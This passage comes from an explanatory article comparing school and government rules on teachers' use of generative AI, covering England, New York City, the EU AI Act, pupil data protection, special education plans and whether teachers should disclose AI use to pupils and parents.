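- ask the school's data protection officer or IT lead for advice
- check that the school has approved the type of tool
- find out how the tool uses personal data
- check the facts in the output
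- "acknowledge or reference the use of generative AI in your work"

The last instruction is easy to miss on a page about data protection. It leaves unclear who should see the acknowledgement, whether a worksheet counts as "work", and how much AI help a teacher can use before having to mention it.

In 2025 the ministry issued training materials telling teachers to be transparent about AI. The BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports that Julia Adamson of BCS, the professional body for IT, replied that teachers would want to know exactly how to tell parents. The March 2026 page doesn't explain how.

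The guidance is clearer about data. Schools should be open about how they use AI tools, and parents, pupils and staff should understand how their personal data is processed. A school could do this in its privacy notice without telling parents that AI drafted a particular worksheet.

Schools can set their own rules within the law, so teachers in neighbouring towns may face different ones. More national rules are coming. *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (Tes, 2026) reports that the ministry hired a consultancy for £300,000 in August 2026 to write standards on how teachers should use AI and other technology.

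### New York City

New York City has the largest school system in the United States, and it published two sets of rules in 2026. The first, which New York City Public Schools (2026) released in March and opened to public comment until May, sorted uses of AI by the colours of a traffic light. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* reproduces the list, and these are the entries that matter most to teachers:

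| Colour | What it meant | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Never allowed | Grading, deciding on placement or discipline, monitoring behaviour, writing special education plans |
| Yellow | Allowed with careful judgement | Finding patterns in data on pupils, translating or adapting material for pupils who are learning English or have disabilities |
| Green | Encouraged | Exploring lesson ideas, planning units, drafting letters, formatting, scheduling |

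Under this list, asking AI for ideas for the seasons lesson was green. Translating the worksheet into Spanish for a bilingual class was yellow, and qualified staff had to review the result. Sepúlveda, the Dallas teacher who has ChatGPT translate everything, would have needed that review.

In September, New York City banned generative AI tools for pupils from the age of two to the end of eighth grade, at about fourteen. The ban lasts one year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils. It doesn't cover teachers. They may still use AI for planning if the tools meet the city's safety standards, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

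The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, set out the rules for the 2026–27 school year in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The rules no longer mention the three colours but keep most of the red list. Teachers may not use AI for grading, for monitoring behaviour or for decisions about pupils, and they remain responsible for the quality and accuracy of what they produce. England, by contrast, allows teachers to use AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework.

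City staff can use only tools that have passed a central review. The review covers data privacy and security. It does not yet cover bias or whether a tool helps pupils learn, but the city says it is working on this. An approved tool could still give ten hours of daylight for December, or suggest harsher behaviour plans for pupils with Black-sounding names. Schools and staff also may not accept software as a gift if it would normally cost money, which could rule out some free offers to teachers.

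The city expects teachers to check what AI produces. In a statement to The Classic, a New York school newspaper, it said that educators remain "fully accountable for all content they produce." Francis McCaughey, a social studies teacher, told the paper that his pupils need authentic historical sources to prepare for exams, but AI sometimes invents a document by combining several real ones. He now uses the time he once spent searching for sources to check that they exist.

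New York requires much less disclosure to families. Schools will notify parents when high school pupils take part in an approved AI programme, but the rules contain no similar requirement for material that a teacher drafted with AI. The March list did require a disclaimer on AI translations of routine letters that no qualified person had reviewed, as a fallback for when review wasn't possible. The disclaimer had to explain how families could ask for clarification.

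### Ohio, North Carolina and UNESCO

American states differ in how much they leave to districts. Ohio's 2025 budget law required every school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. Districts could use the state's model policy or write their own, so teachers in Ohio should have a district policy but need to look up what it requires.

In January 2024, North Carolina's education department published detailed recommendations that districts don't have to follow. It sums up its advice to users with the acronym EVERY: evaluate the output, verify the facts against reliable sources, edit the prompt, revise the result, and remember that "you" are responsible for it. The last step includes being open about whether and how you used AI. The department also warns staff not to give AI tools information that identifies pupils. North Carolina asks more of teachers on disclosure than New York City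 does, but only as a recommendation.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its guidance on generative AI in education and research in September 2023. The guidance is aimed mainly at governments and is not binding. UNESCO recommends that governments protect users' data and that schools and universities check that tools are ethically and educationally suitable. It says the companies that provide the tools should label AI-generated content, which leaves open what a teacher should tell a class.

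UNESCO's most useful advice on checking comes from a short guide to ChatGPT that it wrote for universities earlier that year. The guide includes a flowchart by Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI policy. Users first ask whether it matters if the output is true. If it does, they ask whether they have the expertise to verify it, and then whether they are able and willing to take full responsibility for any inaccuracies they miss. If the answer to either of the last two questions is no, it isn't safe to use ChatGPT for the task. The historian covering physics lacks the expertise to verify the output, and under this test should start from a textbook instead.

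### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what they are for. The strictest rules that still permit a use apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act lists four kinds in education. These are systems meant to:

- decide on admission, or assign people to schools and courses
- evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the result steers their learning
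- assess what level of education someone should receive
- monitor pupils for cheating during tests

Lesson planning isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so a teacher in Lyon who asks a chatbot for a worksheet on the seasons is not using a high-risk system. A school that buys software to grade the end-of-unit exam probably is using one.

Some planning tools may be harder to classify. For example, a tool might read pupils' quiz answers and decide who gets the easy, middle or hard version of the next worksheet. Its maker may sell it as a planning tool, but it evaluates what pupils have learned and uses the result to steer their learning. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. A school should ask the vendor in writing which category the tool falls into.

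Companies that make high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools that use such systems must follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge of that oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the later date covers education. Older summaries, including some that schools still circulate, may give the August 2026 date.

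The delay doesn't affect the Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, which has applied since February 2025 and has exceptions for medical or safety reasons. A tool that claimed to plan the next lesson from how bored pupils looked on camera would already be illegal.

The Act contains two labelling duties that are easy to confuse. The first requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. Pupils may not see the mark, and it may be lost when a teacher retypes the text.

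The other duty falls on whoever uses the AI. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A worksheet for thirty pupils isn't published to inform the public. A statement on the school's website about a plan to merge with another school might be, but a head who reviews it properly and takes responsibility for publishing it wouldn't have to label it.

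A document like the Newfoundland education plan would be a much better example of what this duty covers if an EU government had published it. Officials would no doubt have claimed the exception for reviewed text, since people had worked on the plan for 18 months. Whether the exception applied would then depend on whether a review that misses fifteen non-existent sources still counts as a review.

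Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has also required organisations that use AI to take steps to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use it sensibly and recognise its risks. This includes schools that provide AI tools for teachers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the duty by having governments encourage such training instead. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, lists AI literacy among the provisions that the Omnibus changed. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) still advises organisations to document their AI literacy measures "in a proportionate way." A school could start with a dated list of who attended each session. Training is useful whatever the law requires, because teachers who have never heard of fabricated references won't look for them.

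### Why pupil data is the hardest problem in planning

Checking what the AI produces protects pupils from its errors, but it doesn't protect the information the teacher typed in. If a teacher pastes a pupil's medical history into a chatbot, the school may have broken the law even if the resulting worksheet is perfect. The teacher can correct a worksheet error the next day, but it may be impossible to get back a diagnosis that has gone to an outside company.

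This mistake is tempting when planning lessons because AI gives better answers when it has more detail. A teacher who asks for "a worksheet on the seasons for twelve-year-olds" reveals nothing about any pupil, but adding "Adapt it for Maya, who has epilepsy and missed six weeks of school" will get a more useful result and disclose a pupil's name, medical condition and attendance record.

According to the law firm Muckle LLP, the English ministry recommends that schools don't put personal data into any AI tool. The ministry's own data protection page is a little more flexible. It tells staff who choose to enter personal data to check first that the tool protects the data and doesn't use it for training. In the page's example, an administrator gives a free AI tool notes about a pupil's behaviour, gets a draft email to the parent, and only then adds the child's name and class.

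Removing a pupil's name may be enough for an ordinary email, but it doesn't always make the child anonymous. If a condition affects one child in 200, a secondary school with 1,000 pupils would have about five children with it, or one in each of five year groups. If the tool or its maker can tell which school the account belongs to, "a Year 8 pupil with this condition" may identify one child. The ministry warns that some tools collect a school's location and internet address as well as the text that staff enter.

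A teacher might also upload pupils' essays to an AI tool to find out what to teach next. In its 2023 paper, the ministry told schools that pupils own the rights in their original work, and that schools mustn't let AI companies train models on it without the right consent or a legal exemption. For a child, a parent or guardian has to give consent.

### Plans for pupils with special educational needs

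The risk is greatest with plans for pupils with special educational needs. In the United States, a team that includes the parents writes an Individualized Education Program (IEP) for a pupil who qualifies for special education. This legal document describes how the child is doing, sets goals for the year and lists the support the school must provide. A 504 plan, named after a section of a 1973 civil rights law, sets out adjustments such as extra time in tests. England's closest equivalent to an IEP is the education, health and care plan, which legally obliges the local authority to arrange the educational support it specifies.

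These plans draw on medical reports, psychological tests and sometimes details of family life. They are also long, repetitive and slow to write, and teachers like to give that kind of work to AI.

The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 57% of special education teachers in the United States had used AI to help with an IEP or 504 plan in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. Fifteen per cent had used it to write a plan in full. The survey covered about 800 teachers of all kinds, so the special education group was small and the percentages are approximate. The 57% also includes lighter uses such as summarising a plan, and it doesn't show how many teachers typed in names or diagnoses. Still, if the figures are roughly right, New York's rule forbids something that more than half of US special education teachers have at least partly tried.

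The city bars AI from developing these plans, as Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* for the television station WABC in September. The chancellor is less direct, stating only that qualified professionals develop all special education documents. A teacher's argument that a plan drafted by AI and revised by a professional meets that description would probably fail, because the chancellor's sentence also appeared under the red heading in March.

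Besides privacy, a good reason for the ban is that US law requires a plan to fit the individual child, while AI models tend to produce goals that sound right for many children with the same diagnosis. "Will identify the main idea of a text in four out of five attempts" could appear in thousands of plans. Parents who think a plan doesn't fit their child can take the school to a hearing. A teacher who accepted that goal because it read well would have trouble explaining to the parents or a hearing officer why it suited this child and why four out of five was the right target. Mirończuk's test of authorial warrant was designed for researchers, but failing it here can have legal consequences.

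A summary can also leave out something the teacher needs to know. A science teacher who has five pupils with plans might upload all five plans and ask for a one-page digest. This gives the tool the pupils' personal data, and if the digest omits one pupil's right to extra time, the teacher won't notice unless they also read that pupil's plan.

A teacher can use AI to carry out a child's plan without giving it the plan. In New York's March list, adapting material was yellow and writing the plan itself was red. For the seasons worksheet, the teacher could read the plan and then ask for "a version with one instruction per line, a reading age of eight and a labelled diagram of the Earth's tilt." This request contains nothing about the child.

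### How school rules compare with journal rules

England and North Carolina both tell teachers to be open about using AI. New York City's rules mostly cover checking and data and hardly mention disclosure, which people who compare teaching with research often say is true of school rules in general.

| Source of rules | Checking | Tools | Pupil data | Telling pupils or families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
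| England | Check facts; teacher and school are responsible | Approved by the school | Avoid entering it, or get advice first | Acknowledge AI use; explain how the school uses data |
| New York City | Teacher is responsible for accuracy | Approved by the city | Approved tools only | Notice about programmes that pupils use |
| North Carolina (advice) | Verify against reliable sources | Districts should vet them | Don't identify pupils | Be open about whether and how AI was used |
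| UNESCO (advice) | User should be able to verify the output | Schools should vet them | Governments should protect it | Tool providers should label output |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Extra rules for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Mostly left to data protection law | Label some public-interest text that nobody has reviewed |
| Most large journals | Authors answer for the whole paper | Mostly the author's choice | Mostly left to research ethics rules | Statement naming the tool and its purpose |

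Ohio isn't in the table because each district sets its own rules. The main difference between schools and journals is how precise their disclosure rules are. A medical journal that follows ICMJE tells authors what to report and where to put it, and can reject the paper if they don't comply. England's education ministry has one line asking staff to acknowledge AI use, but it doesn't specify what wording to use, how much use requires acknowledgment, or any penalty.

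Some of this has a practical explanation. Data protection law already binds schools, and regulators can act against those that break it, so officials have good reason to write about data in detail. A journal can also ask about AI once, when an author submits a paper, whereas a primary teacher may prepare 25 lessons a week and submit none of them to anybody. If English teachers took the ministry's line literally, they might have to put a note on every quiz, slide and vocabulary list made with any help from a chatbot.

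## Should teachers tell pupils and parents that AI helped?

England's education ministry asks teachers to acknowledge their use of AI, but most American educators have seen no need to. *Should Teachers Disclose When They Use AI?* (Langreo, 2024) reports a national survey of 1,183 US teachers, principals and district leaders by *Education Week*'s research centre, in which 80% said it wasn't necessary to tell pupils or parents when teachers use AI to plan a lesson. Most said the same about creating assignments and tests. Opinion was more evenly divided on grading and feedback, where 48% saw no need to disclose, according to Edutopia's *What Worries Me About Teachers' Use of AI* (2026).

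### What parents, pupils and teachers want

Parents want to know much more than educators think they need to. A poll for the National Parents Union (2026), a US advocacy group, surveyed 1,527 parents of public school pupils in May and June. Of these, 84% thought schools should disclose whether and how staff use AI, and 10% thought they shouldn't. Slightly more wanted to be told if the school would share their child's information or assignments with AI (87%) or if their child would be using it (88%).

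The two surveys conflict less than their figures suggest. They are two years apart, and the question to parents covered lesson plans, materials, grading, schedules and school policies together, so a parent who cares only about grading would have said yes. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks to disclosure, and people seldom turn down information when no drawback is mentioned.

British adults distinguish between teachers' uses of AI. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults reported by Tes, 59% accepted teachers using AI for administrative tasks, but almost two-thirds opposed using it to mark coursework. Parents may also be content to leave many of the decisions to schools. *8 in 10 parents trust education staff on AI* (2026), from the Scottish teaching union EIS, reports that 80% of UK parents trust education staff to make decisions about AI in their children's learning. However, the Trades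 Union Congress published that poll while campaigning for staff to have more say. A parent can also trust a teacher's decision and still want to hear about it.

Few pupils seem to object outright to teachers using AI. In Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026), 77% of almost 4,000 people aged 13 to 18 in the UK wanted their teachers to use AI to support lessons, for example in planning or to make complex work easier to understand. The publisher sells AI products to schools, so it had a commercial interest in that result. But 73% also named a quality of their teacher that AI could never replace, such as empathy.

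Some teachers may keep quiet out of embarrassment. In a YouGov survey for Bett, an education technology company, 44% of 1,023 UK teachers felt they were "cheating" when they used AI for core teaching tasks, according to Schools Week's *Two in five teachers feel they’re ‘cheating’ when using AI*. They have some reason to worry, since most experiments find that disclosure slightly reduces trust, but their embarrassment doesn't affect whether pupils need to know.

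### Reasons to say nothing

Many educators compare AI to tools and sources they already use without disclosing them. A Louisiana teacher told *Education Week*'s researchers that parents don't know which websites the teacher takes material from, so "there is no need for them to know" about AI either. Mark Erlenwein, a New York high school principal, told Langreo that he doesn't credit Excel for helping with the school's budget.

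The comparison between AI and Excel works for credit. *Should Educators Put Disclosures on Teaching Materials When They Use AI?* (Young, 2024) cites Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi. Watkins favours disclosure but points out that schoolteachers rarely tell pupils where they got their materials. The comparison works less well for accuracy, because Excel doesn't make up a total when it lacks the figures. Teachers therefore have reason to check an AI-drafted worksheet more carefully than a textbook page, and labelling the worksheet doesn't replace that check.

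Erlenwein makes an exception for sample essays, and thinks teachers should tell pupils when AI wrote one they are shown. This seems right, because pupils study sample essays to see how a person writes one.

Pat Yongpradit leads TeachAI, a consortium of education groups that develops guidance for schools. He told Young that teachers are in a different position from pupils, because pupils hand in work for someone to evaluate, whereas teachers already know how to do the work and are only making it more efficient. TeachAI's own toolkit is stricter, and says that if a teacher or pupil uses an AI system, "its use must be disclosed and explained."

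Yongpradit's argument explains why a pupil has to declare help that a teacher needn't mention. It doesn't fit every teacher, though, because a history teacher covering physics doesn't already know how to do the work. It also doesn't apply when AI judges a pupil's work. Yongpradit thinks teachers should disclose AI grading, as well as AI use in anything they put on Teachers Pay Teachers.

Labels could also become so common that nobody reads them. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey found that 76% of 9,408 teachers in English state schools use AI for their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 61% use it to create resources. But Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that in late 2025 only 14% of teachers in England had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, nearly all of them for just part of it. If those lessons were typical, a primary teacher with 25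 lessons a week would need to label three or four.

That is manageable, but it leaves out quizzes, letters and reports, and the number will probably grow. A pupil who has seen "AI helped" on forty quizzes is likely to skip the same words on an essay, where they matter more. Alana Winnick, who directs educational technology for a school district in New York State, used to end emails to colleagues with "Written in collaboration with artificial intelligence." She told Young that she did it to make AI use seem normal, and that she didn't expect anyone to need such a note in ten years.

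### Reasons to tell

Kelly Clancy, the founder of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told The Classic that pupils have a right to know whether "a human or a machine" is teaching and evaluating them. The claim is stronger for evaluation than for teaching, because a pupil may change how they write after reading a comment on an essay, and may take the comment as their teacher's opinion of them. If they don't know that AI wrote it, they can't decide how much weight to give it.

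Clancy's claim is weaker for teaching. If a science teacher explains the seasons with a lamp and a globe, a person is teaching the class, even if AI drafted the worksheet. The claim would be stronger if the teacher simply read out a lesson planned entirely by AI.

Others favour disclosure because it sets an example. Glenn Kleiman of Stanford's education school wants teachers to show pupils how they evaluate AI's answers and what doesn't work. Jacob Singer, who teaches English in Tacoma, Washington, told Langreo that he would probably always tell pupils, whatever the school's policy.

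A label on a worksheet does little of what Kleiman describes. The science teacher could do much more by showing the class the answer key with the wrong daylight figures and asking them to find the errors. That would take five minutes, and pupils would learn something about both AI and the Earth's tilt.

The last argument is that teachers should follow the rules they impose on pupils. The high school English teacher who wrote the Edutopia article tells pupils that people who won't be open about what they used are "telling on" themselves, and thinks this applies to teachers too. That conclusion is too hasty, since many people leave out AI use simply because they think it is trivial. But pupils notice when teachers don't follow the same rules, and one told the teacher that this was another way for teachers to be "hypocrites".

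Disclosure doesn't necessarily answer the charge of a double standard, and it can make the double standard easier to see. A New York pupil told The Classic about an assignment labelled at the top as AI-generated. She thought it unfair because "we get punished heavily for the same thing they're openly doing."

Some defences of AI use make teachers look more hypocritical. In Al-Sibai's *Hypocrite Teachers Are Telling Students Not to Use AI*, a Sacramento teacher defends using AI to support grading on the grounds that teachers have earned credentials. Aidan, a high school pupil, objects that AI grading teaches pupils that older people and superiors can do what others can't, and the appeal to credentials rather supports that objection.

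A better defence is that teachers and pupils do the work for different reasons. Maths teachers have long had answer keys that their pupils may not use. Pupils work through the problems to learn how to solve them, while the teacher needs the answers to mark thirty books. This defence is weaker for new teachers, who may still be learning the subject by planning lessons, as Kirschner argues. It also doesn't excuse carelessness, which was a large part of the best-known complaint.

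### The Northeastern complaint

Ella Stapleton, a student at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT in her professor's lecture notes for a course whose syllabus barred students from unauthorised use of AI. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that she had made a formal complaint and asked for just over $8,000, her tuition fees for the course. According to Fortune (2025), the professor, Rick Arrowood, later admitted using several AI platforms and acknowledged the need for transparency. The student newspaper The Huntington News reported that he told the *Times* the notes were online resources he hadn't used in class, and that he hadn't noticed any problems with them at the time.

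The university rejected the claim. Its AI policy, last revised on 31 March 2025, requires attribution for AI-generated content in a scholarly publication or in material submitted to a body that requires attribution (Northeastern University, 2025). Lecture notes aren't normally either of these, so Stapleton had a weak case on disclosure. The policy also requires staff to check AI output for accuracy and appropriateness. A prompt left in the notes suggests that nobody had read them closely, so Stapleton had a better case on checking.

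About six weeks after the story broke, Northeastern University published its *Standards and Recommendations for the Use of Generative AI in Teaching* (2025). The document makes instructors responsible for checking and revising AI output before they share it with students. It says instructors don't always need to follow the same practices as students, but "should consider" explaining in the syllabus how they use AI and disclosing its use in assessment. A university committee must review any use of generative AI to grade open-ended work, but multiple-choice tests are exempt.

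Disclosure to students therefore remained a recommendation. A working group drafted the document and consulted all faculty members, so the complaint may not have prompted it.

Northeastern is right that lecturers and students have different duties, but that doesn't excuse the professor. One reason to object to a student handing in unread AI text is that nobody has thought about what it says, and the same is true of AI-written notes that a lecturer hands out unread. Handing out the notes unread was hypocritical if the professor would have marked a student down for doing the same, though using ChatGPT to write them wasn't hypocritical in itself.

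A label wouldn't have helped much either. Northeastern's sample syllabus sentence, like Kent State's, says that the instructor has checked the AI-assisted material, which would probably have been false for these notes. Refusing to refund the whole fee was still reasonable, since one careless set of notes doesn't make a course worthless.

### From brainstorming to support plans

Most people who have considered the question say the answer depends on how the AI was used. One way to sort uses is by Resnik and Hosseini's thresholds for disclosure in research, which depend on whether AI generates content, analyses it or makes decisions. The table applies their criteria to six common uses in schools, from the least to the most in need of disclosure.

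| What AI did | Resnik and Hosseini's criteria | What the school should do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested ideas for a lesson | Optional | Nothing, unless somebody asks |
| Drafted a worksheet | Disclose | Cover it in a general notice |
| Translated a letter to parents | Disclose | Put a note on the letter if nobody has checked it |
| Wrote feedback on a pupil's work | Disclose | Tell the pupil each time, and say what the teacher read |
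| Helped to grade a pupil's work | Disclose | Tell pupils beforehand, and have the teacher decide the grade |
| Drafted an individual support plan | Disclose | Ask the parents first, if the rules allow it at all |

The criteria are too blunt for schools because they put five of the six uses in the same group. They treat the seasons worksheet like a paragraph in a journal article because AI generated both, although pupils can question the teacher who hands out the worksheet. A better threshold for schools is whether the AI's output judges a particular pupil, uses that pupil's work or personal data, or goes to someone who can't easily check it.

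Katie Datko, who directs distance learning at Mt. San Antonio College in California, told Young that brainstorming might not need disclosure, but that instructors should cite AI when it is a "co-creator of content". By that standard, teachers would cite AI on most worksheets it drafts. Pupils would gain little from the citation, because knowing that ChatGPT drafted a worksheet doesn't tell them whether its figures are right. In the Turkish trial, pupils whose teachers planned with AI were slightly less motivated, and labelling the lessons wouldn't have made them more interesting. That result is a good reason for parents to ask how much a school relies on AI, and the school can answer them in a general notice.

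Wespieser reports that 41% of teachers who use AI for schoolwork have used it for letters to parents. A head who signs an AI-drafted letter in English has read it and can answer for it, so parents don't need a note saying AI helped. The head can't answer for a translation they can't read, though. A mistranslated trip date is a nuisance, but mistranslated instructions for a child's medicine could be dangerous. New York City's March guidance required professional review of translations of critical communications. Someone who reads both languages needs to check those letters, even if they carry a note.

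Jane Rosenzweig, who directs the Harvard College Writing Center, told Young that she would "absolutely expect" an instructor to tell students if ChatGPT generated feedback on their writing. She assumes that students wrote what they hand in unless they say otherwise, and imagines that they assume the same about her comments.

Interviews in England suggest why pupils care. For *‘They want You to Read Their Work’*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers, most with little experience of AI, about a trial tool that gave feedback on spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary. They also spoke to nine pupils aged 13 to 17. One teacher thought pupils would stop putting effort into their writing if they believed it went straight to an AI marker. A pupil said it was demotivating to know that "no one's ever going to check it". Another pupil saw an advantage in using AI, because a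 teacher with thirty pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush them.

The pupils had heard only a description of the tool, and nine people can't show how common a view is. But the interviews show that pupils want to know whether the teacher read their work, so a disclosure about feedback has to tell them this, not only that AI helped.

Some pupils already guess when a teacher has used AI. Hifsa Khan, a New York pupil, told The Classic that feedback on a slideshow didn't feel as though a person had read the slides, because AI calls a structure "effective" without pointing to a specific line. If Khan's teacher had read every slide, saying so might have helped.

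The British Council's *Checklist for teachers* (2026) tells teachers to inform learners that AI is contributing to their assessment and how, to get their written consent before putting their work into a tool, and to disclose AI-assisted grading in official records. It also says teachers should never rely on AI-generated marks alone to decide a learner's grade. That last rule matters most, because a pupil who learns that AI gave them a C needs a person who can explain the mark and change it. An automatic score on a multiple-choice quiz needs much less explanation, because anyone can check the answers against the key.

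Recommendation letters are similar to grading, although the pupil may never see them. A survey by the research group foundry10, cited by The Classic, found that about a third of teachers had used AI to help draft them. Asking AI to tidy a letter that contains the teacher's own observations is harmless. But if the AI supplied the praise, the letter misleads the university, which relies on the teacher's knowledge of the pupil.

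**Support plans.** Wespieser reports that teachers in England use AI to draft targets for education, health and care plans. Telling parents afterwards is too late, because the teacher may already have given the software the child's diagnosis. Parents also help draw up these plans, and they can't do so properly if they think a specialist chose a target that came from a chatbot. Where the rules forbid this use of AI, as in New York City, telling parents doesn't make it acceptable.

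### What to say

A teacher can explain planning and worksheets once, at the start of the year, and again if their practice changes. Feedback, grading and unchecked translations need a note every time. For a class, the teacher might say:

> I use AI to draft some of our worksheets and quizzes. I check the facts and change things to suit you, but if you spot a mistake, tell me. I read all your written work myself, and I decide your marks. I'm asking you to write your essays without AI because writing them is how you learn to do it. If you think that's unfair, let's talk about it.

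The last two sentences address the complaint that a label alone does not. According to Al-Sibai, Jon Gold, a history teacher in Rhode Island, takes a similar approach. He tells his classes how ChatGPT helps with lesson plans and tells them not to use it for essays or research. The Edutopia article advises teachers to keep asking pupils how they feel about this difference.

On an essay, the teacher might write:

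> AI suggested the comments on spelling and punctuation. I read your essay, checked those comments and wrote the ones about your argument.

On a routine letter that nobody has checked:

> A computer translated this letter from English, and nobody has checked the translation. The English letter is on the back. If anything is unclear, please phone the school office.

The note has to be in the parents' language, so the school should pay a person to translate it properly once and reuse the translation.

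A teacher who doesn't volunteer that AI drafted a worksheet should still say so if a pupil or parent asks. Keeping quiet about something trivial is usually harmless, but a false answer isn't, and people lose more trust when they discover concealment than when they hear about AI use at the start.

### One notice for the whole school

A school could tell all parents about routine AI use in one notice instead of labelling each item. This would also spare the honest teacher from being the only one in the building who admits to it. The notice might read:

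> Our teachers may use school-approved AI tools to draft lesson plans, worksheets and letters. The teacher checks this material and is responsible for it. AI does not decide your child's marks. We will tell you before we put your child's work or personal information into an AI tool, and ask for your consent where we need it. If you have questions, you can ask your child's teacher or the school office.

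In a February poll by the National Parents Union (2026), 47% of parents said their child's school had provided no information about its AI policies that school year, and 57% said it hadn't asked parents for their views. About four in five wanted to be involved in decisions about AI, though half of those said they needed more information first. When it launched policy tools for families in May, the National Parents Union (2026) complained that most parents had found out about AI in classrooms "too late". An expert quoted by Education Week (2025) advises school leaders to explain their plans, including how pupils could benefit, before parents discover AI use for themselves.

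Families can easily miss a notice. The CRPE, a US education research centre, reports that 96% of families with a child in elementary school said the school had communicated no AI policy or didn't know of one. The figure for secondary schools was 83%. Some of those families may well have received a policy and forgotten it. A school should therefore repeat the main points at a parents' evening, and still put a note on the feedback, grades and translations that need one.

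The school also has to know how its teachers use AI. Only 23% of US teachers polled in spring 2026 said their school had a formal policy on this, according to Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Where rules exist, teachers may not know about them. When Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers in England every day, asked about using AI to write school reports, 27% of heads said their school allowed it under specific rules, but only 11% of classroom teachers said the same. If a head promises parents that AI doesn't decide marks but hasn't first told the teachers, that statement may be false.
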